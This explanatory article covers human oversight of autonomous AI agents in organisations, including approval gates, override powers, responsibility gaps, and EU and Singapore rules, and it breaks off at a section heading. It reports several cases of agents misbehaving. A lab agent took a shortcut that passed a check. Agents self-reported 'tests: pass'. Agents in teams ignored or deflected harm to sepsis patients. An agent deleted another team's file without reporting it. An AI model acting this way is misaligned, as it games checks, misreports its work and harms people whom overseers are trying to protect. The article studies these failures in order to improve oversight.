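# Human oversight and override of autonomous AI agents in organisations

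## What it means to oversee and override an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems. Human oversight means supervising an agent so that people notice its failures and can deal with them. An override is a person's power to refuse, change, stop or reverse what the agent does or has decided. Organisations now let agents change code, move money and answer customers, and they rely on people to keep the agents in check. But "oversight" can mean a manager approving every payment or an engineer reading a log once a month, so people need to distinguish between its forms before they can design oversight or judge whether it works.

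IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, distinguishes two things that determine what an agent can do. The agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent that can only read supplier records cannot move money, however freely it plans. If an agent has access to the bank account, it can do damage even by following a fixed procedure badly.

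### One invoice, step by step

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in its Business Central accounting software and the eleven steps meant to turn a supplier's emailed invoice into a correct entry in a business's books. Human control starts before any email arrives, when an administrator sets the agent's permissions and the business using it chooses which mailbox it monitors. Microsoft recommends an internal mailbox that suppliers cannot write to, so that an employee sees each invoice first and has a chance to spot fraud.

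When an invoice comes in, the agent imports the PDF and a supervisor reviews it. The agent extracts the text and looks for the supplier in the company's records. The language model reads the labels and fields on each page of the software and picks the next action, rather than following a fixed script. If an error message appears, it changes what it entered and tries again. Each action is a tool call, a request from the model that ordinary software carries out.

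If the agent cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks the supervisor, who can help it find the right one or tell it to create a new record. A new record is blocked at first, and no invoice from that supplier goes further until a person unblocks the record, usually after calling the supplier's finance department. The agent then drafts the invoice and marks the fields that need review. The supervisor confirms or corrects them and finalises the draft, which nobody can edit afterwards. Microsoft also provides a timeline for each task, showing the main steps that the agent and the people took.

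The result is an entry in a list of purchase invoices. Microsoft's agent does not make payments, look for anomalies or match invoices against purchase orders. An agent that made payments would need one more point at which a person could act, just before the transfer, because IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. Microsoft intends some of the steps at which a person can now act to become optional over time, depending on how the customer configures the agent.

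### In command, in the loop and on the loop

Three terms for how people oversee AI systems recur in policy and sales talk. The European Union's expert group on AI defined them in its 2019 ethics guidelines, under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, though the group thought this was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

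Practitioners do not stick to this usage. Mondaq reported that the McKinsey consultant Sagar Shah, speaking at a London conference in September 2026, used "in command" to mean that the agent takes no binding action without sign-off, and "in the loop" to mean that a person can redirect the agent while it works.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what the person's contribution causes. A process with a human in the loop produces no decision until that person acts, while a process with a human on the loop runs by itself unless the person steps in to prevent or alter the result. In practice, one can tell them apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A manager is in the loop if a payment sits in a queue until they approve it, and on the loop if the payment leaves after an hour unless they object. The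 manager's screen may look much the same in both cases. By that test, Shah's "in command" is the same as "in the loop". The phrase is more useful in the expert group's sense, for authority over whether and where the organisation uses the agent at all.

One person can hold several of these positions. The supervisor who unblocks a new supplier is in the loop for that decision, and may also be on the loop, watching the agent's other work. A colleague who reads the log every Friday is also on the loop, but she reads it too late to stop payments already made, though she can still change the rules for next week's.

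Baum and Laux argue on conceptual grounds that a person acting as a gate, who must click "approve" on everything, provides no real oversight if they do so without judgment, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect better. How much a particular gate protects depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions submitted for review that the reviewer refuses. An organisation has to measure this rate.

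### Five powers that go by the name of override

People use "override" for at least five different powers. Several of them appear in two clauses of Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents. Under these clauses, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. For an agent that handles and pays invoices, the five powers are as follows.

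| Power | What a person does | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action | Leaves a new supplier blocked, or rejects a payment | The person has to act before the action takes effect |
| Change an action | Corrects an amount or an account code in the draft | The draft locks once the supervisor finalises it |
| Pause the agent | Halts its work while somebody investigates | Earlier actions stand, and unpaid invoices pile up |
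| Reverse its work | Cancels an entry, or asks the bank to return a payment | The money may not come back |
| Change its goal or rules | Lowers the payment ceiling, or forbids the agent to create suppliers | Only later actions are different |

A company can have one of these powers and lack another. For example, a clerk may be allowed to correct an agent's drafts but not to change its instructions, and so have to keep correcting the same mistake. Stopping an agent does not reverse payments it has already sent. The form of the decision also matters. IMDA suggests that a yes or no suits a simple request, such as access to a database, but that a person reviewing an agent's plan may do better to edit it. Formal power is not enough on its own, and an organisation has a responsibility vacuum when nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it.

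### What a person needs before a button is any use

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people who use an AI agent delegate discretion as well as action, whereas people who rely on a seatbelt or a sensor delegate only an action. The agent interprets the user's goal, turns it into a plan and carries out the plan with tools, revising it as errors come up. Each step can go wrong. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

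A clear case comes from a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speeds and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it looked at how the agent had reached its answer. An invoice agent could fail in the same way by copying last month's account codes onto a bill for something else, and a check of totals would miss the error because the total would be correct.

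Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls do.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool calls as well as the output.
- Control: the person can limit the agent's tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others.
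- Timely intervention: the person can pause, redirect, revise, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other parts of oversight. A pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the products that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes control, but put less emphasis on knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

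They sort oversight by when it happens. Steering comes before the run and includes hard limits, such as which folders the agent may open or how much computing time it may use, and guidance, such as going over the plan with the agent or giving it context. The laboratory's staff argued about how much guidance to give. A sparse prompt left the agent to guess at the method, but a detailed one risked doing the scientific work for it.

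Monitoring happens while the agent runs, and the agent usually acts faster than a person can read. Passi and Singh therefore advise builders to show a few telling cues instead of a full log. The project's lead researcher had such a cue in a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong frame, an error that can occur because two programming languages in the analysis number video frames differently.

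Auditing happens afterwards, and it is difficult because there is so much to read. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, so checking how they reached their answer meant reading 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself is not a reliable shortcut, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

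The laboratory cases show how a failure gets past a competent person, but not how often that happens. They also provide more evidence about auditing than about monitoring, because the laboratory's staff examined runs afterwards and did not watch the agents continuously.

### Setting limits before the agent runs

Some agents act too fast or too often for anyone to watch. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking. No driver can correct it in the moment, but a person can decide beforehand how sensitive it should be. They call this anticipatory oversight. IMDA likewise notes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

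Baum and colleagues use a dilemma to defend the idea on philosophical grounds. Suppose the head of a research group has an agent to handle her correspondence, which runs to dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews overall patterns later, the harm has already happened. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it may have a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

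So she writes down in advance what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes and which take priority when they conflict. It limits what the agent may do, with which data and with whom. It also includes wider considerations, such as her duty to her students, for cases the rules do not settle, and triggers that hand a case back to her, for instance when the agent is uncertain or the stakes are high. The agent then runs, she inspects the record, and she revises the agenda for the next round. She can still intervene during a run, on terms the triggers set in advance. The agenda only states what she intends, so something also has to make the agent follow it, whether its training, restrictions inside its decision process or outside barriers on what it can reach.

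The division of labour has a precedent in Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which splits a supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues argue that as automation grows, monitoring gets harder to do without defeating its purpose, and the useful work moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

IMDA's framework includes a case study of limits set in advance on an agent that handles money. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. This is the company's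 own description of its system, and it gives no figures on how often the limits have stopped a bad payment.

Nobody can foresee every case. IMDA acknowledges this and recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda does not have to be complete, and they treat its contents as defaults with exceptions. For example, a standing permission to decline press requests no longer applies if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. Inspection then reveals what the person had not written down. Baum and colleagues also work on the assumption that the same fact can be a moral reason for an action in one case and against it in another, which would make a complete list impossible.

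Advance oversight therefore does not require perfect foresight. Inspection does less for whoever suffers the first unforeseen harm, because it comes after the event. Triggers help if the agent, or a monitor, recognises that a case is new. IMDA also advises organisations to deny by default any new kind of action for which they have no approval policy, but this works only where the action itself is new. It would not have stopped the refusals to the students, which were all permitted actions, and it would not stop a payment under the ceiling to a long-standing supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed.

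Baum and colleagues also admit that written agendas and regular inspections can become a formality that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. They acknowledge that the routine takes time and attention that an unsupported person will not have, and that whether the agenda covers the case that arises still depends partly on luck. They conclude that if present systems cannot meet the scheme's technical demands, organisations should postpone high-risk deployments until they can. Their account covers a single person supervising one or more agents. It would need further work to cover several people sharing the oversight, or an institution acting as the principal, which is the normal situation when a company pays its invoices.

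## Deciding who answers for an agent's actions

When a company uses agents to handle payments or run software, several people influence each action. An administrator sets the agent's permissions, an engineer writes its instructions, a reviewer approves the action and a manager decides how much work the agent should do. After a bad payment, each of them can blame another. The person who answers for an action has to explain it, repair the damage and accept the consequences. An organisation can choose that person in advance, but this achieves little if they have no control over the agent or cannot understand what it does.

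### Authority without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives the most explicit model of how this goes wrong. It covers software teams in which agents produce code changes, automated checks test them, and a person approves each change before it goes live.

In their model, a person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their formal right to trigger it, whether or not they understand it. A person has capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the decision, what it changes and how it might fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the original material, such as the code and the record of the agent's actions, so even an expert can lack it on a busy day. To prevent a responsibility vacuum, one person must have both authority and capacity. It is not enough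 for a director to approve changes they cannot follow while working beside an engineer who can follow them but has no right to approve them.

Two rates determine how often this happens. G is the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H is the number that a reviewer can understand per day. While G is no larger than H, the reviewer can examine every decision. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each one and the review gets worse. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review fails altogether once G exceeds some multiple τ (tau) of H. The reviewer then has too little time to understand a decision and relies on substitutes such as a green tick. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review because the reviewer still signs off without understanding the decision.

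The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as deploying code or making a payment. It also assumes that agents can always produce more decisions than a fixed number of staff can check, that a person must approve each decision separately, that nobody is responsible for a whole batch, and that the organisation rewards speed over thoroughness.

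Romanchuk and Bondar argue for this model but do not measure anything. They give no value for τ, which would vary with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the tools, and they hold that the conclusion follows from the assumptions without empirical validation. They are right about the arithmetic, since some G will exceed any fixed H. But a particular company cannot use the arithmetic to work out whether it has passed the threshold, and the arithmetic does not establish that review collapses suddenly. An overloaded reviewer might read one change in ten carefully and approve the rest without proper review. The vacuum would then cover nine changes in ten and would grow gradually as G rose, without any threshold.

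### Why more automated checks can widen the gap

After a failed deployment, software teams usually add more automated checks that run whenever somebody proposes a code change, a practice called continuous integration. These checks can show that the code is well formed, builds and passes the existing tests, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the change does what anybody wanted.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that extra checks can leave a busy reviewer understanding less. Green ticks are quicker to read than code, so the reviewer looks at the ticks and spends less time on the code. Over months, the team stops reading the original material as a matter of routine, though reviewers can still open it, and H itself falls. The change doesn't show in the records, because an approval based on careful reading is logged the same way as one based on a tick.

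A simplified program that coordinates agents illustrates the problem of deciding who answers for an agent's actions. It treats a task as finished when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the agent has repeated the declaration. A second program accepts the text "tests: pass" as proof, although an agent can write those words without running a test. If the agent's change later causes an outage, every part will have worked as its designers intended, and the reviewer will point to checks that relied on the agent's own report.

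This argument depends on how people behave, and Romanchuk and Bondar support it with older research on over-reliance on automation, not with measurements of code review. They also treat checks mainly as signals to a reviewer. But a check can reject a faulty change before any person sees it, which lowers G. It can also enforce a standing policy, which is a set of rules fixed in advance for which actions are allowed, refused or sent to a person. An extra check may therefore do harm if it only adds another passing result to each decision the reviewer sees. It helps if it takes decisions out of the reviewer's queue, though somebody still has to answer for the decisions it settles alone.

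### Forty agents and one reviewer

A company might have 40 agents, each making six irreversible changes a day, and one reviewer who can understand 24 changes a day. Over eight hours, she could spend 20 minutes on each of 24 changes, but only two minutes on each if she reviewed all 240. If she reviews 24 properly, the other nine tenths go live without anyone having understood them.

The company could hire nine more reviewers. Ten people reviewing 24 changes each would cover exactly 240, with no slack for holidays or difficult cases. This also assumes that they stay equally alert all day, although attention tends to fall in long sessions. If the company doubles its agents, it needs twenty reviewers. The expense can be large. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that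 human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

Alternatively, the company could make fewer changes, either by running only four agents at full pace or by keeping all forty and limiting each to three changes in a five-day week. Romanchuk and Bondar list this among their remedies and acknowledge that it gives up the speed the company bought the agents for.

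They also propose that one person answer for a whole batch, such as all of a day's changes to the billing system. She would set the conditions under which agents may make changes, read a sample, watch the results and stop the work if the results get worse, but she would not approve each change. If ten of the 240 changes are harmful and she reads 24 at random, she has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only two are harmful, the chance is 19 per cent. Her sample will probably reveal a fault that agents keep repeating, but it will usually miss a rare one. Because these changes are irreversible, finding a fault afterwards only protects the next batch. Batch ownership therefore suits errors that are frequent and individually small, but somebody still needs to understand a transfer large enough to bankrupt the company before it is made.

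In Romanchuk and Bondar's last option, the organisation declares that the system itself makes the decisions, and the organisation as a whole accepts liability for the results. They concede that this makes the vacuum official for individual decisions but does not remove it.

### One role that accepts the remaining risk

A company might instead make the holder of one role answerable for whatever the agents do. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) defines such a role, called a responsibility anchor. The anchor is a person or institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject a piece of software's residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the testing. Under its definition, a product owner or a security owner can be an anchor, but an agent never can, however much work it does.

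Wang and Liu separate the authority to accept a change from the technical permission to make it. An administrator who can merge a change may have no right to accept its business risk, and that right may belong to a compliance officer who cannot deploy anything. To find who actually holds the authority, they propose comparing the written rules, what the software permits and who accepts or rejects changes in practice. If these differ, no one can validly accept a change until the organisation resolves the conflict.

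Wang and Liu's running example is an online shop whose system marks orders as "active" or "cancelled". The shop wants a new status, "expired", for orders that close because the customer did not pay in time. Agents can add the new status throughout the code in minutes, but somebody has to decide what happens if a payment arrives just after the order expires. In a firm with one final anchor, that person decides. In a firm where the heads of orders and of payments each hold a veto that the other cannot remove, both must accept. If the head of orders has accepted and the head of payments has not, the change is pending, even if it has passed every test. If nobody validly holds the payments role, the change is not ready for acceptance. They offer this as a theory for later studies to test.

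Naming an anchor settles who has authority, but it does not increase that person's capacity to understand what the agents do. Wang and Liu point out that a founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty remains the sole anchor. The same founder may be in a responsibility vacuum as Romanchuk and Bondar define it, because she now accepts changes that she has no time to understand. One accountable executive at the company with 240 changes a day would understand no more of them than the reviewer did.

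The executive, however, can change the conditions in ways that a reviewer at the end of a queue cannot. She can cut the number of agents, pay for reviewers, demand better evidence or stop the work. A responsible owner, in this fuller sense, is the named person or role that accepts the remaining risk of an agent's work and can suspend it. Her job is to choose among the other remedies. For a batch of changes, she can understand the limits, the samples and the error rate even when she cannot understand each change.

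### A safety lead in a team of agents

Experimental evidence suggests that naming one responsible party changes what gets done, but it comes from AI agents rather than people. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across twelve tasks that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why the teams were less aligned and tried to fix the problem.

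In their main task, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a project-manager agent split the work into eight parts and eight coding agents built one each. They ran each arrangement about thirty times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

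With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. A Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all of these less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and said that another agent should deal with it, or said nothing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s experiments on bystanders who failed to help in emergencies.

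Across all five models, the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random, so they can say what each structure caused. The 84 per cent is weaker evidence that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign those.

The researchers tried many changes to the team. In the most successful single change on the sepsis task, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to alter any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points. In a second task, a news recommender, agents had to keep misinformation out of a list of 50 articles while attracting as many views as possible.

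| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably close the gap. Telling coders to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close it either, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. These results count against the common managerial idea that safety is everybody's job. One agent with a clear remit and the power to change other agents' work did better than eight agents who shared the duty.

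On the recommender, though, the lead alone made almost no difference, and the three behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write ten consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics scores above those of a single agent. Combining a lead with a document was the most dependable remedy across the three kinds of task.

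The lead in these experiments was an AI agent, which had no job to lose or colleagues to offend, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about human safety officers. A company that runs teams of agents can apply the result more directly by giving one agent responsibility for the whole product. The company will still need a responsible human owner, because it cannot hold the lead agent to account.

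### The Accountability Horizon

Some theorists doubt that naming an owner can work at all once agents are autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem to this effect. They picture an organisation as a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow from one to another wherever the output of the first influences the second. They then set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

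- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any of it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns networks with a mixed feedback loop, a path that leads from a person through one or more agents and back to that person. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its supervisor would not approve by the share of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ (lambda) be the lowest autonomy among the agents in mixed loops, and let n be the number of people and agents in the smallest such loop. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, no division of responsibility can meet all four requirements. They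 call the limit 1 − 1/n the Accountability Horizon, and it is about 0.67 for a loop of three.

The proof assumes that each agent partly does what its human would do and partly acts on private information. It also assumes that a party has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it has some effect on it, and that the feedback dies down, so that the people and agents settle into a single stable pattern.

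Some outcomes then depend only on how the members of the loop adjust to one another, and under attributability, outsiders bear no responsibility for them. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, no member can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every forecast depends on an agent's private choices. The foreseeability requirement therefore limits the n members' combined responsibility to n × (1 − Λ). With three members and Λ at 0.7, the limit is 0.9, which violates completeness because at least one tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned.

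Feedback between an agent and its reviewer prevents anyone from dividing the outcome into separate contributions. The agent reacts to the reviewer, the reviewer reacts to the agent's new behaviour, and the result comes from the exchange. The agent cannot foresee that result either. Tibebu and Shemtaga contrast this loop with a legislature whose staff review AI-written drafts, where the drafting system does not react to the staff within the same decision. They argue that because influence runs one way in that case, people can trace and divide responsibility at any level of autonomy. In this model, more audits of a loop help only if they make the agent more predictable, which amounts to reducing its autonomy.

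Real organisations meet some of these assumptions. Loops, for example, are common. An invoice agent that asks its supervisor about an unknown supplier and acts on the answer forms a loop of two, for which the limit is 0.5. But the product of two fractions exceeds 0.5 only if both do, so more than half of the agent's actions would have to fall outside what the supervisor would approve, and an accounts department would soon stop using such an agent. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented hospital example, Λ is 0.175 against a limit of 0.67, while in their invented trading firm it is 0.62, close to the limit. Their test of the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks shows that the formulas agree with one another, but nobody has yet estimated these quantities for a working company. The assumption that feedback dies down also excludes runaway loops, such as trading agents that amplify one another's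 moves, where a company might most want an answer.

The foreseeability requirement is harder to accept. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing that she has a one in twenty chance of hitting a cyclist, and hits one. Most people would hold her fully responsible, because she took a risk she had no right to take. But the requirement caps her share of responsibility at 5 per cent, and no one else could have foreseen the collision much better, so completeness fails here too, even though no AI agent is involved. The example also undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of that claim requires the members' probabilities of foresight to add up to at least 1, which they do not for unlikely accidents.

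The theorem therefore still allows a company to name a responsible owner by role, as when a chief executive answers for a factory fire. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that organisations can keep full accountability at high autonomy if they give up the first two requirements. The owner may then answer for an outcome that she neither caused nor could have predicted.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an agent's actions can fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

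In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recounts how people argued over whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver was at fault. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge, although the automated system had failed to identify the woman and brake. The failure was not the system's alone, because the driver's job was to watch the road and she could have braked. But it is hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, and other people had designed that job.

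The reviewer with 240 changes a day is a clearer case. Her name is on every approval, but two minutes is not enough to understand any of the changes. If one she approved wipes out customer records, she will look careless to anyone who reads the log. An organisation can guard against this by asking, before it gives someone the job and again before it blames them, whether they could know about a problem and stop it in time. Passi and Singh's four conditions (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) make a good checklist. Where they are not met, responsibility should move up to whoever set the pace and the staffing.

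A responsible owner is less exposed to unfair blame, provided that she can actually suspend the agent and refuse to accept its risk. An executive who accepts a risk with good information and the means to reduce it can fairly be held responsible if the harm occurs. If her superiors overrule her whenever she tries to slow the agents down, she is in the crumple zone as well.

### Duties under EU law

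The law only partly settles who is responsible for an agent's actions. Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. AI that companies use to screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness is included. An agent that only enters invoices normally isn't, however autonomous it is.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to override and halt the system, understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

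Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

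In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, Article 26 requires the same person to have both authority and capacity. It sets no limit on how many decisions that person may handle in a day, so a company could appoint a trained and authorised overseer and still overload her. A regulator might argue that giving her ten times too much work is a failure to support her. The duties fall on the organisation, so appointing an overseer does not transfer them to her.

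Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Lawyers also worry about agents that delegate work to other agents. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the emerging liability rules assume a single agent, whereas a main agent may now divide a request among specialised agents from several companies. The customer who suffers a loss deals with one firm, but the error may have started in another firm's product.

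### Singapore's expectations for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that they apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include AI agents. Under the guidelines, a bank remains accountable for AI in the services it delivers, even if another company built or runs it. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), a bank that cannot bring the risk of an outside product within its limits should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the product.

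MAS expects a bank's board and senior management to oversee AI risk with clear lines of accountability. They need not set up a special AI committee if existing bodies can do the job. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the inventory should name the people accountable and the approved uses, and that risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has. MAS expects much stricter controls for credit decisions than for proofreading emails or summarising internal notes, where basic rules on confidential information are enough.

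These are supervisory expectations, and institutions can meet them in phases. The sections on oversight and on identifying and assessing risk apply from 7 October 2027, and those on testing, monitoring and human control apply a year later. The guidelines do not yet specify how many decisions one reviewer can answer for, or when a bank may let an agent act without a reviewer. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

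In July 2026, MAS, banks and technology companies published a separate white paper on the agent's actions themselves, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that it proposes real-time safeguards to keep agents within preset mandates and risk limits. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) describes checkpoints that validate an action before the agent carries it out, with industry pilots to follow. Under such a scheme, the person who writes the mandate takes on much of the responsibility that a reviewer would have at an approval gate.

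## Choosing which actions wait for a person

An organisation that has named a responsible owner still has to decide which of an agent's actions wait for a person. Its standing policy should allow some actions, refuse a few and send the rest to an approval gate, where they wait until a person or an automated check allows them.

### Listing and grading the actions

The first step is to list every action the agent's tools and permissions allow, including actions nobody expects it to take. An agent with a general database login can delete records even if its instructions mention only reading them. Someone who knows the business then grades each action. In The Business Times, Pan names customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as the relevant factors. He thinks a suspected fraud case or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgment, while an agent that assembles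 documents within tight permissions may not.

Pan does not explain how to get from these factors to a decision. For an agent that enters and pays invoices, the result might look like this (the grades are illustrative):

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss | Uncertainty | Who bears the loss | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's record | Nothing to undo | Very small | Low | The company | Allow |
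| Draft an invoice entry | Yes, until the supervisor finalises it | Small | Moderate | The company | Allow |
| Pay €300 to a known account | Sometimes | Small | Low | The company | Allow, and check a sample later |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | All later payments | High | The company and the supplier | Send to a person |
| Pay €20,000 to a new account | Often not | Large | High | The company and the supplier | Send to a person |
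| Delete the payment log | No | Hard to estimate | Low | The company and its auditors | Refuse |

Changing a supplier's bank details gets a severe grade because of the payments that follow, even though the edit itself is easy to undo. Deleting the log is never part of paying invoices, so blocking it outright does not interfere with that work. The same payment tool sends both €300 and €20,000, so the policy has to depend on the amount and the recipient as well as the tool's name.

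People outside the agent's task are easy to forget. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of software components. Anyone who looked only at the free space would have counted the result as a success, but the agent had deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

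Reversibility also comes in degrees. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 public complaints about AI agents into four levels of harm. About 41 per cent involved no real damage, 38 per cent a recoverable loss, 17 per cent a real cost to recover and 3.4 per cent irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model assigned the levels, and people choose what to complain about, so these percentages are not accident rates. The four levels can still be used as a scale for the "can anyone undo it?" column.

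A company with hundreds of tools might want a language model to grade them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, using only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it agreed with human annotators about the main action 90 per cent of the time. Yan then simulated banning each category of action. The bans missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. When the system sent low-confidence cases to a person, the share of tools that should have been stopped but could pass without review fell to 11 per cent, while needless interruptions rose to 7 per cent. Yan concludes that such a classifier should not be a security boundary on its own. It could still produce a first draft for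 a person to correct.

### Four times at which a person can look

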